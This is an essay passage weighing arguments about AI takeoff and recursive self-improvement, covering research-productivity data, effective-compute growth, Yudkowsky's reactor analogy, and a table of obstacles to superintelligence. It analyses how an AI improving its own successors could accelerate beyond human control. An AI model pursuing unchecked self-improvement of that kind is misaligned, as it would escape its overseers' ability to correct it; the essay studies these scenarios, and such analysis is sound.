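Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish to catch go first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Thorstad also cites Bloom and colleagues, who found that the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years only because the industry put far more labour and money into research.

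Thorstad is right that the cause lies in the problems, so replacing human researchers with AI won't remove it. But the chip figures don't imply that a feedback loop would die away. Over those 43 years, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about 4 doublings. That gives an r of about 5, far above the threshold of 1. Chip research was done by people, whose number didn't double every time the number of transistors did, so it didn't explode.

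This estimate of r is too high for a software loop, since Bloom and colleagues count spending on equipment as well as on people. Software may also run out of good ideas sooner than chips did. Still, the example shows that progress can accelerate despite a steep fall in research productivity, if the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of research.

Genewein and colleagues argue that AI could expand research quickly. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more chips and better software, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after a little over a year, although they admit that the tenfold figure includes some growth from higher spending. If only software improved, at threefold a year, the same increase would take about two years and eight months. Chip companies needed four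 decades to expand their research that much. The argument covers only the thinking involved in research, since more AI researchers don't make physical experiments run faster.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates the possible outcomes with a nuclear reactor, without claiming that intelligence works the same way. Let k be the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed ones, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Here too, the time each loop takes matters as much as the return.

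The argument for k below 1, as Yudkowsky presents it, is that most problems require searching through exponentially many possibilities, so the benefit grows only with the logarithm of the work. Suppose an AI puts in 1,000 units of work and gains ln 1,000, or 6.908 units. If it reinvests the gain, the next result is ln 1,006.908, or 6.915, only 0.1% better. Such a loop would stall almost at once. It would stall because the computation is difficult, so the same thing would happen even in a perfectly predictable world.

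As evidence that k is well above 1, Yudkowsky points to human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain doesn't seem to get exponentially harder. People also invented agriculture, science and computers without being able to use the gains to enlarge or speed up their own brains, which an AI could do.

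The evolutionary argument is weak evidence about takeoff. Yudkowsky calls its short version incredibly oversimplified, and it covers only the rise to human-level intelligence, so it can't rule out a ceiling just above that level. The reinvestment argument is stronger, because AI systems already help to improve their successors. But it shows only that AI has a feedback loop that people lacked, and the loop's strength has to be measured.

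Thorstad replies that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. That standard is fair for the claim Thorstad is criticizing, that growth will keep accelerating until machines are many times more intelligent than people. It is too strict for the more modest claim that AI progress might become ten times faster for a few years. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, which makes such a speedup a real possibility but doesn't make it likely.

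### Which obstacles come from randomness

Genewein and colleagues list seven obstacles that could slow the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, with a possible counter to each. The last column of the table, added here, shows whether each obstacle has anything to do with environmental entropy.

| Obstacle | Possible counter | Role of randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Good training data run out | Models learn from simulations, from practice and from data they generate | Some: a model can't infer facts that its data don't contain |
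| Money, chips and energy can't keep growing | AI earns more money and becomes more efficient | None |
| Today's kind of neural network isn't good enough | AI helps researchers find a better kind | None |
| Research gets harder | Better AI needs fewer experiments and costs less to run | Little: smaller improvements are harder to distinguish from noise |
| AI can't form concepts that people don't already have | Large groups of AI systems still go far beyond human level | Little: new concepts need testing against the world |
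| Nobody can grade superhuman work | AI helps to write tests and give feedback | Some: feedback on open-ended problems is often sparse and noisy |
| Governments or companies slow AI down on purpose | Economic and military competition | None |

Most of the counterarguments describe things that might happen. The one about grading is the least convincing, because Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that testing for general ability at superhuman levels is still unsolved. An AI that improves itself needs to know which changes are improvements. It can check this quickly in mathematics and much of programming, but not in the slow, one-off tasks that benchmarks also leave out.

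Takeoff could therefore be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. They point out that software efficiency could accelerate without capabilities doing the same, for example if capabilities had a hard ceiling.

Two measures of the same system can improve at very different rates. In Ord's example, as a system approaches perfect accuracy, the average time between its mistakes rises towards infinity, while its accuracy rises only towards 100%. On a task with real randomness, accuracy could not get past some limit below 100%, and the time between mistakes could not get past some finite limit, however many times software efficiency doubled.
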